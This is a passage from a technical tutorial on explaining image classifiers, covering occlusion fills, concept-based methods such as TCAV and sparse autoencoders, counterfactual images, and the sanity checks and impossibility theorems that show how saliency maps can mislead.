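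For this reason, Kelly and Chockler also compute regions that are both sufficient and necessary, which they call complete. For the washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.757 on the complete region alone, higher than on the whole picture. With that region hidden, the network classified the picture as a toilet seat. To bring the confidence back down to 0.6, they had to add pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, until 82% of the picture was visible. These pixels lowered the confidence even though the network classified them as a washbasin on their own. In the toy cat, the two ears form the complete region and the whiskers are the adjustment.

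A sufficient set of pixels can also stop being sufficient when more of the image is revealed. Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labelled "ladybug", as it did the full photograph. Adding 10 or 20 more pixels from the same photograph (the paper gives both numbers) changed the label to "newt". A claim that certain pixels are sufficient therefore holds only when the rest of the image is hidden, and only for the particular fill used to hide it. This is compatible with Fong and colleagues' finding that evidence accumulates steadily, because they chose the best region at every size.

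### What replaces the hidden part

A photograph with a grey square in it is unusual, and one with half its patches missing is more so. The classifier's training data may have contained nothing like these images, so its score could change because of the fill and not the missing evidence. Every method in this family has this problem, as do tests that delete pixels to score an attribution map.

Chockler and colleagues argue that a partly covered picture is a valid input. Objects do block one another in real photographs, and covering some pixels leaves the others unchanged, but neither fact guarantees that a network treats the cover as missing information. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region revealed on a plain background may look like a balloon. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared eleven fills on one ResNet and found that some moved pictures much further from ordinary data than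 others did. The network also classified some of the fills with high confidence when it received nothing else, so those fills are not neutral for that network.

Blurring a region avoids hard edges but removes less information than filling it with black or white. *Hide and Seek* (2026) points out that a strong blur destroys detail but largely preserves the region's average colour, while a black or white fill erases both colour and structure. If a classifier recognised ginger cats by their colour, blurring the fur might barely change the score, and the map would wrongly suggest that the fur was irrelevant. *Hide and Seek* also includes a fill that shifts only the colour. Comparing these fills can show which property of a region mattered, as well as where the region was.

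The size of the effect can be striking. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for masks that preserve a vision transformer's output when blur covers the rest of the picture. The same masks then gave very different results with a grey fill:

| Picture | Class probability, grey fill | Class probability, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Coucal (a bird) | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Someone would conclude from the grey fill that the visible region was not enough, and from the blurred fill that it was more than enough. The comparison favours blur because the search used blur to find the masks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* attributes the gap to the coarse context that blur leaves behind. If that is right, the evidence for the coucal was the visible region together with the blurred remainder, and a text that mentions only the region omits part of the evidence.

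To keep the altered picture realistic, some methods fill the hidden region with plausible content generated by an inpainting model, a network trained to complete pictures. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* introduced this for LIME in 2019. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) does the same with a newer model, LaMa, and can also extend the hidden area beyond the superpixel's border. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues that such fills keep pictures close to the training data, while masking and blurring do not.

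An inpainting model that fills gaps realistically may put the removed evidence back. Given a cat with one ear hidden, it will probably paint another ear, and given a cat's face without whiskers, it may add whiskers. The toy score would then stay at 1.5 each time, and occlusion would return $(0, 0, 0)$. *Back to the Baseline* shows a real case. One attribution method had selected random pixels and another a structured region, but the inpainting model rebuilt the same content from both, so the two methods got identical deletion scores, which reflected the inpainting model at least as much as the classifier.

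A generated fill can also add evidence for another class. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the most important patches as the classifier's second-ranked class. It repaints at most half of the image because beyond that point the generator often just adds another object.

No fill is neutral for every classifier. A grey fill tests the effect of removing everything in a region, blurring tests the effect of removing detail, and inpainting tests the effect of replacing the region with something typical. For vision transformers, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes a variant of RISE that samples a subset of the tokens instead of covering pixels, so no fill is needed. However, a network trained on complete images may also react oddly to missing tokens.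 For other networks, it is sensible to try at least two fills, trust the regions that matter under all of them, and name the fills in the evidence record.

### The number of runs

The table gives typical costs for one picture, not counting any extra work to produce the fill.

| Method | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64 × 64 square in steps of 8 pixels | 442, including the original picture |
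| LIME, default settings | 1,000 |
| RISE | 4,000 for VGG16, 8,000 for ResNet50 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 300 forward and backward |
| Extremal perturbations | 1,600 forward and backward for each size, 9,600 for six sizes |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 for 10 regions, about $10^{15}$ for 50 |
| KernelSHAP | as many copies as the user chooses to sample |
| ReX | varies with the picture |

Kelly and Chockler report that their ReX-based programs take an average of 6 seconds per picture on a ResNet50 to produce all their types of explanation. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to explain one photograph with LIME. Occlusion, LIME and RISE can process many altered copies at once because no copy depends on the result of another, whereas a search for the best mask has to take its steps in sequence. If the fill is generated, the inpainting model also has to run for each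 altered copy, which can easily take longer than running the classifier.

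## Identifying the features detected and the changes that would alter the decision

A saliency map that is brightest on a puffin's beak does not show whether the beak's triangular shape, orange colour or ridges raised the puffin score. Painting the beak grey and running the classifier again would test the colour. But this method only tests features that someone thinks to change, and the network may rely on one that nobody has considered.

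### Testing a concept that the user supplies

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures whether a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. To test whether stripes matter for "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The program runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records the layer's activity for each picture as a vector $h$. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of vectors. The concept direction $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

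Next, the program takes 100 zebra pictures and computes, for each one, how the zebra score would change if the layer's activity moved very slightly in the striped direction:

$$D(x) = \nabla_h S_{\text{zebra}}(h(x)) \cdot v$$

This number is a directional derivative. If it is positive for 80 of the 100 pictures, the TCAV score is

$$\frac{80}{100} = 0.8$$

The 0.8 means that 80 of the 100 derivatives were positive, not that stripes contribute 80% of the zebra score. If the 80 positive derivatives were 0.01 each and the 20 negative ones were −1 each, the average would be −0.192, so moving towards "striped" would lower the zebra score on average despite the high TCAV score. The TCAV score also describes the class rather than any one zebra. Saturation affects TCAV too, because it uses derivatives. In the toy cat classifier, 100 pictures with both ears would give "ears" a TCAV score of 0.

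A TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. In a standard ResNet, only averaging and a weighted sum follow the last feature maps, so the derivative at that layer is the same for every picture and the score is always 0 or 1.

A meaningless direction can also score 0.8, since pictures of one class often have similar gradients. Kim and colleagues therefore train many directions for the same concept, each with a different set of random pictures, and discard the concept unless the scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test doesn't detect badly chosen examples, so if most of the striped pictures show fabric, the direction may represent fabric rather than stripes.

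Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a case where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on pictures with the class name printed on them, varied the share of wrong names, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had depended on them. The TCAV scores followed that dependence closely. Crowdworkers who saw saliency maps from the same networks picked the more important concept, image or caption, only 52% of the time.

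### Labelling the network's own units

Starting from the network's own units avoids having to guess the right concept. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes in the outputs of many others and produces one number. In convolutional networks, researchers usually call a whole channel a neuron.

People can inspect a neuron by looking at the pictures that activate it most, or by generating a picture that activates it as strongly as possible. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* used both methods on a version of CLIP, a model that places images and text in one vector space, and found most of its neurons easy to interpret. One neuron responded to a picture of a spider, to the printed word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man.

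Inspecting thousands of neurons by hand is slow, and three programs automate the work in different ways.

Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) uses a collection of pictures in which people have outlined about 1,200 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each channel, it finds the value that the activity exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, enlarges the feature maps to the size of the pictures and marks the areas above that value. It then compares the marked area $M$ with the outlined area $L$ of each concept, over the whole collection:

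$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 1,500, and 500 pixels belong to both, the result is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The concept with the highest value becomes the channel's label if that value exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, so a channel labeled "dog" may respond to many things besides dogs.

MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) writes free descriptions instead of choosing from a list. It collects the image regions $E$ that activate a neuron most and gives them to a captioning network, which Hernandez and colleagues trained on people's descriptions of such regions. Simply taking the most probable caption would produce a lot of vague labels, because "animal" fits almost any picture of an animal. MILAN therefore looks for the description $d$ that is much more probable for these regions than it is in general:

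$$d^* = \arg\max_d \ \left[ \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d) \right]$$

The constant $\lambda$ controls how heavily common phrases are penalised. Suppose "animal" has a probability of 0.3 for these regions and 0.2 in general, while "striped legs" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. With $\lambda = 1$, the ratios are 1.5 and 100, so MILAN chooses "striped legs". Hernandez and colleagues also used the labels to edit a classifier that had learned to rely on words printed in its training pictures. They switched off neurons whose descriptions mentioned text, and the classifier became more accurate on pictures where the printed words were misleading, which is better evidence for the labels than their looking right.

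CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels neurons without using descriptions written by people. It runs a set of pictures through the classifier and records how strongly each one activates a neuron. It then uses CLIP to measure how similar each picture is to each word on a list, and labels the neuron with the word whose similarities best match the neuron's activations. The program labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes. However, the labels depend on which words are on the list. If it contains "zebra" but not "stripes", a stripe detector may well be labelled "zebra", and a text generator would then give the detection of a zebra as the reason for classifying the picture as a zebra.

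All of these labels describe what activates a neuron. They don't describe how the neuron affects the class score, and the lettering on the car in Zeiler and Fergus's occlusion test showed that the two can differ.

### Placing concepts in the picture

Concept relevance propagation, the method that Achtibat and colleagues used on the woodpecker, connects a channel to both the class score and the pixels. It runs relevance propagation from the score down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and continues to the image, producing a map for that channel alone. The sharing rules pass relevance down in fixed proportions, so the maps for all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary map.

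For the puffin, the beak's relevance of 4 might consist of 3 from a channel labelled "orange", 1.5 from "triangle" and −0.5 from "ridges". An ordinary heatmap shows only the 4. If the channel names are accurate, the breakdown shows that colour counted most towards the label and the ridges counted slightly against it. To help name the channels, Achtibat and colleagues choose example pictures by a channel's relevance rather than its activity, because a channel can be very active in pictures where it contributes nothing.

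A concept may also be spread over several channels. CRAFT (Fel and colleagues, 2022) finds such combinations. It cuts pictures that the classifier assigns to one class into crops, records the activity of every channel for each crop, and puts the results in a table $A$ with one row per crop. Because the activity comes from ReLUs, no entry is negative. The program then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones, also without negative entries:

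$$A \approx UW$$

Each row of $W$ is a pattern of channel activity that serves as a concept, and $U$ records how much of each concept every crop contains. For example, if there are three channels and the two concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a crop with activity (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. A person can name a concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

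CRAFT measures the importance of concepts by varying their amounts at random and calculating how much of the variation in the class score comes from each. It also traces each concept back to the pixels. If a concept looks like a mixture, CRAFT can repeat the procedure on that concept's crops in an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues applied CRAFT to a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 had labelled "shovel". It found one concept for dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and another for ski trousers, presumably because people wear them to clear snow. A heatmap would have highlighted the astronaut's legs without showing why they contributed to the label "shovel".

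The user has to choose how many concepts CRAFT looks for. If the number is too low, CRAFT merges different concepts, and if it is too high, CRAFT splits one concept into several near-copies.

### Sparse autoencoders

CRAFT describes one class at a time with a few concepts. A sparse autoencoder builds a single, much larger set for everything a layer does. It rewrites the layer's activity $h$ as a longer list of units $z$, most of them zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list:

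$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active units. A layer of 768 numbers might become 20,000 units, of which perhaps 50 are active for any one image patch. Researchers hope that each unit then stands for something nameable, even if the original numbers did not.

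*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) popularized the approach using a small language model, and several groups applied it to vision models in 2025. Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP and found that the pictures activating a single autoencoder unit resembled each other more than those activating a single CLIP neuron. When they increased a unit's activation inside the image encoder of LLaVA, a vision-language model, LLaVA's descriptions changed accordingly, so the units affect what later parts of the model produce.

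Joseph and colleagues measured this effect more systematically and found that only 10 to 15% of CLIP's neurons and autoencoder units could steer its output in a clear direction. For most units, therefore, readers can infer little about the output from a convincing name. The autoencoder still provided thousands more steerable units than CLIP's neurons did, because it has far more units overall. Suppressing selected units also made CLIP harder to mislead with words written on objects.

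In 2025, Fel and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the same vision model with similar data could produce sharply different sets of units. They proposed a version that ties every unit to combinations of real data points, which makes the sets more stable. With an ordinary autoencoder, a sentence such as "the network detected a curved beak" might depend on which training run supplied the units. Summary interpretability scores don't show whether it does, and in language models they often fail to separate what the network has learned from structure already in the data.

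The reconstruction is never exact. If the class score is 8 with the original activity and 6.5 with the reconstruction, 1.5 points come from something that no unit represents. An evidence record should include both scores.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Much of the case for sparse autoencoders rests on the claim that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, the convolutional network also called GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented it as a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and called such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated ones together because they rarely occur at the same time. Bricken and colleagues cited neuron 4e:55 as a reason to train an autoencoder.

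Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, publicly rejected this reading in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the company Goodfire, he argues that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, he describes opening the familiar grid of pictures and asking for the first time what they had in common. His answer was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

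The description "cat or car" doesn't predict the neuron's other responses. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also reacts to V-shaped flames and fox faces. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and reports that round shapes inhibit the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* notes that the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

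These examples make a shared shape quite likely, but there are only a handful of them, and cat legs are not an obvious V. A stricter test would show the network plain V shapes of many sizes and materials, along with round-faced cats and cars seen from the side, and measure how well the shape alone predicts the neuron's activity. According to HeadTopics, a 30 October revision of the essay says that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape connects them. This is slightly more cautious than saying that it was never a cat-and-car neuron.

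When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, at the same size and on the same data, he judged 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, whereas superposition would predict that they start to mix unrelated things. He attributes most remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one during training.

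This is a problem for the standard account of InceptionV1, although he relies on his own judgement of what counts as interpretable. It is also less helpful for explaining an older classifier, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it.

The replies have focused on how loosely he defines a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. On language models, thezvi objects that the jump from 1.7% interpretable neurons in 2023 to about 90% now is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison using GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, in which he now finds one main meaning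 for about 70% of 500 sampled neurons.

Explanations based on readable neurons would not necessarily be short. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, finds that neurons in language models are sparse and that people can describe them concisely. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 language models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold.

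Measuring polysemanticity in vision models raises the same question of definition. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (OMahony, 2023) describes a neuron that responds most to peacocks and vans, and uses clustering to separate its pictures into two groups. Another neuron's pictures form two or three groups, depending on the distance at which the procedure stops merging groups. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) multiplies three measures: how cleanly a neuron's top pictures fall into clusters, how well the clusters match labelled categories, and how different their meanings are according to CLIP. Cats and cars would probably score high on all three, so 4e:55 would count as polysemantic on this index even if the V shape explained all its responses.

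The label matters more than the theory for a written explanation. If the evidence record calls 4e:55 a "cat face" detector, the text for a photograph of a car may claim that the network detected a cat's face. "V-shaped front" would be correct for both a cat and a car, but it wouldn't explain why the network tells them apart. Later layers have to combine the V with other evidence, such as fur or headlights. Cammarata would probably agree, since a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* recommends asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

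### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image needs no names for neurons or concepts. It is the smallest realistic change to the picture that makes the classifier give a different label:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} \ d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } f(x') = c' \text{ and } x' \text{ looks real}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two pictures, and $c'$ is the new label. The changed picture must look real, because otherwise the smallest change is usually a faint pattern of noise, called an adversarial perturbation, that alters the label while the picture looks the same to a person.

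The meaning of "smallest" also affects the answer. Suppose the toy classifier says "cat" when the score is at least 1, and each ear and the whiskers can fade gradually from 1 to 0. The score of 1.5 has to fall just below 1. If $d$ adds up the amounts of fading, the smallest change fades the two ears by slightly more than 1.5 in total and leaves the whiskers alone. If $d$ adds up the squares of those amounts, the smallest change fades each ear by about two thirds and the whiskers by about one third. Both results are correct because they answer slightly different questions, even though only the ears seem to matter in the first and all three features seem to matter in the second.

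Recent methods use diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. DiME (Jeanneret and colleagues, 2022) adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph and then lets the generator remove it, with a correction at every step. Leaving out scaling factors and the fresh noise that each step adds, the update is

$$x_{t-1} = \text{denoise}(x_t) - \lambda_c \nabla L_{c'} - \lambda_d \nabla d$$

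$L_{c'}$ is large when the classifier does not yet give the new label, so its gradient moves the picture towards that label, while the gradient of $d$ moves it back towards the original. Starting with more noise allows larger changes, from new textures to new shapes. Because the classifier was never trained on noisy pictures, DiME generates a clean version at each step to compute the classifier's gradient, which makes it slow.

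The guidance can still produce adversarial noise. Augustin and colleagues (2022) reduce this noise by combining the classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier, trained to resist such noise, and limiting the angle between the two gradients. The altered pictures look better, but they depend partly on what the second classifier has learned.

The generator also influences which features change. Suppose an age classifier relies only on grey hair, and the generator learned from photographs in which grey-haired people often wear glasses. When the program alters a face so that the classifier labels it "old", the generator may add glasses as well as grey hair. A person comparing the two pictures would reasonably conclude that the classifier uses glasses. To check, one can remove the glasses from the altered picture and run the classifier again. If the label stays "old", the generator added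 the glasses because of its training data.

A generator can also fail to draw the feature the classifier uses. For the classifier that recognised horses by the tag in the corner, a generator trained on pictures without such tags would have difficulty producing one and might draw a horse instead. The resulting image would look like a sensible explanation but hide the classifier's reliance on the tag.

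Sobieski and colleagues (2024) restrict the changes to a region chosen in advance. If the label flips, something in that region must be responsible, though the generator still determines what appears there. Repeating the search with different random noise is also useful, because a classifier usually has many counterfactuals for the same picture and a single one can make its particular change seem necessary.

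### Similar training pictures

Some systems explain a label by showing training pictures instead. The simplest method finds the training pictures whose activity in a late layer is most similar to that of the input. This shows which pictures the network represents similarly, but not whether training on them affected the decision. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how the result would change if a given picture were removed from the training set, but the estimates are often unreliable for deep networks. With either method, the viewer still has to work out what the pictures have in common. The closest matches for the tagged horse might well be other tagged horses, but they would help only if the viewer noticed the tag.

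## How attribution maps mislead

When a saliency map highlights the bird in a picture of a bird, viewers take this as confirmation that the map is right, because they expected the bird to matter. This confirmation bias makes visual inspection a poor test, since procedures with no connection to the classifier can highlight the bird too. An edge detector, for example, marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared an edge detector's output with the maps that common attribution methods produced for an ImageNet classifier, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it.

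Most ImageNet pictures show a single object near the centre, so anything that traces the object's outline, such as an edge detector, will look like an explanation. A text generator would also turn the edge detector's output for a picture of a bird into a plausible sentence about a beak and a wing.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed a test that doesn't rely on how a map looks. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the trained weights. They randomised the layers in order, from the last, which computes the class scores, down to the first. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 steps. A variant of the test randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

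They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks on them. Such a network can only memorise its training pictures. Its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of those pictures, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. If a map looks the same for this network and a properly trained one, it cannot reflect any real relationship between pictures and labels.

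The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed clearly in these tests, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed when the weights were random. After the labels were shuffled, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit.

For gradient × input and integrated gradients, when the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. When absolute values were used, the correlation stayed high, and the bird remained recognisable after several steps of randomisation. Both methods multiply a factor from the picture by a factor from the network, so the bird is still visible when the network's factor is random. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, because the background pixels are zero and so are their products.

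The gradient has a milder form of this problem. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed it in a network with a single layer of random 3 × 3 filters. Each pixel's derivative depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. Within a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the derivative is constant there and changes only near an edge. The map of an untrained network can therefore show neat outlines.

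### Why the last layers can drop out

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same failure in more methods and explained much of it. Several of these methods, including one common rule for relevance propagation, pass down only positive contributions. Each layer then mixes the relevance it receives, and after enough layers the result no longer depends on the starting point.

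Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 40% to the other one. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and the one for "dog" starts with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
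| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the product of a long chain of matrices without negative entries converges to a matrix that always returns the same pattern. The input at the top layer can change only the pattern's overall strength, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference. On VGG-16, the positive-only rule produced nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph.

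Guided backpropagation fails for a related reason, since it discards negative signals at every ReLU. DeepLIFT passed the tests because its positive and negative contributions can influence each other. The basic rule of relevance propagation also avoids the problem because it largely amounts to gradient × input.

Sixt and colleagues found that combining rules, with the basic one used only in the final layers, helps only partly. On VGG-16, the final layers could make one area of the map brighter than another but couldn't change which details stood out within an area. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem.

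They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even when the early layers were random. The method does respond to early layers, but its maps fail to reflect the later layers, which distinguish a cat from a dog.

Computing a second map for a clearly wrong class makes this failure easy to detect. If the maps for "cat" and "fire engine" are the same, they don't support a generated claim that the highlighted ears were evidence for a cat in particular.

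*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues, more modestly, that such maps represent the input information used in the decision but do not score the inputs. It adds that these methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. Such a map could therefore show that information from the lettering under a horse had reached the later layers, even if it couldn't show how much the lettering added to the horse score.

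### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures confounds the test, which compares maps from a trained network and a random one. Untrained networks already respond to shapes, and a picture of only a handwritten digit has nothing else to highlight. The two maps may then agree because the digit is the right thing for both to highlight.

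They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs until it was right about 77% of the time. In their examples, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted only the espresso. The maps for a random network, and for one without the extra training, highlighted both photographs.

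The experiment shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training. However, the evidence consists of example maps, and the extra training may have changed the early layers as well as the late ones, so the experiment doesn't contradict the finding that the method largely ignores the last layers. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to rank methods, since both methods they tried pass it on suitable tasks.

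*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation do badly on the test that randomizes the classifier's weights. But when the researchers covered the highlighted regions with blurred patches, these methods identified the regions that mattered to the classifier much better than the gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients did.

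Part of the conflict comes from how the randomisation test measures change. A common measure is SSIM, which estimates how similar two pictures look. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is very low. A method that ignored the classifier and drew random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

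Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when layers are randomised. They kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the weights in the rest. A smooth lake surface in the image was irrelevant to the output both before and after this change. If the early layers don't respond to the lake, no later layer can use it, so the map should stay dark there. In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry information past each group of layers. Randomising a single late layer of ResNet-34 left the class scores clearly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also look similar.

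These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and his co-authors include several inventors of relevance propagation, so they have some stake in the result, but the argument about noise doesn't depend on that. Their occlusion test also has limits. It uses altered pictures, and any method that finds the main object does well, even if its maps don't distinguish between two classes. Neither critique justifies using methods that ignore the classifier.

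The test is therefore more useful for rejecting a map than for approving one. If the class scores change a lot and the map doesn't, something is wrong, but a large change in the map proves little. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces a vision transformer called HiT, overlooks this. HiT's maps before and after randomisation had little in common, and the paper takes this as a sign that the model relies on the highlighted regions, but maps of random noise would have been just as dissimilar.

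### Different maps for the same prediction

A map can also change when nothing relevant to the prediction has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) show this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by adding a constant to the input values, a common step in preparing images. They find that numerous attribution methods give misleading results even when this shift has no effect on the model. They propose a requirement called input invariance, under which an attribution method should respond to such a transformation only if the model does.

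A classifier with one pixel is enough to see the problem. Let its score be $2x$, and let the pixel have a value of 0.5, so the score is 1. A second version adds 1 to every pixel value and subtracts it again inside the network, giving a score of $2(x' - 1)$ with $x' = 1.5$. The two versions agree on every picture, but some of their attributions differ:

| Method | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
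| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline black | 1 | 1 |

In the second version, zero no longer stands for black. Integrated gradients gives the original answer again if the baseline shifts with the data, so its failure is another consequence of the choice of baseline. Gradient × input has no baseline to adjust. An evidence record should therefore describe how the baseline looks ("black") and give its value after any preparation, because "0" alone is ambiguous.

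Smilkov and colleagues' noise experiment showed that faint changes to the photograph can have a similar effect. People can also make such changes deliberately, and Adebayo and colleagues cite two papers that manipulate saliency maps. Others have altered the classifier itself. Sixt and colleagues mention one study that changed Grad-CAM's maps by slightly modifying the network, and another that designed a biased classifier whose bias LIME and SHAP did not reveal.

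A map from someone with an interest in the outcome is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is fair or sound. An auditor with access to the classifier can get stronger evidence by running it on their own pictures and removing the suspect feature from them, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the lettering.

Attribution rankings can also change when a classifier is retrained. Suppose the left and right ears always appear together in the training pictures. One network may learn to rely on the left ear and another on the right, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would put a different ear first for each network, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong for one of them unless it declares a tie. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. "Complete" here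 means that the ranking has no ties, which is different from the completeness property of integrated gradients. The theorem is not specific to images, but neighbouring pixels and matching body parts are often strongly correlated. This instability is not a defect when explaining one fixed classifier, since the two networks work differently. It becomes a problem when a text describes "how the classifier recognises cats" and the classifier is retrained every month.

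### The impossibility theorem

People often take a positive attribution to mean that more of the feature would raise the score, and a zero attribution to mean that the feature has no effect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither inference is reliable for a large group of methods. As an example of the second, it cites a study of clinical trials which concluded from Shapley values near zero that the corresponding entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

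The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average over several baselines). It is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its term were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

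With only one pixel, completeness alone fixes the attribution. Let the baseline value be 0 and the pixel's value in the picture 0.5. Here are four possible classifiers, all with a score of 0 at the baseline:

| How the score behaves as the pixel brightens from 0 | Score at 0.5 | Attribution | Effect of brightening it slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises steadily | 0.5 | 0.5 | score rises |
| rises to 0.5 at 0.25, then stays level | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
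| rises to 0.6 at 0.4, then falls | 0.5 | 0.5 | score falls |
| rises to 0.25 at 0.25, then falls | 0 | 0 | score falls |

The pixel has the same attribution in the first three classifiers, but each responds differently when it is brightened further. In the fourth, the pixel's attribution is zero even though it affects the output. The second classifier resembles the toy cat example, where integrated gradients gives each ear 0.5 even though fading one ear slightly has no effect. Linearity allows the same construction for any pixel in a larger picture, as long as the other pixels contribute separate terms.

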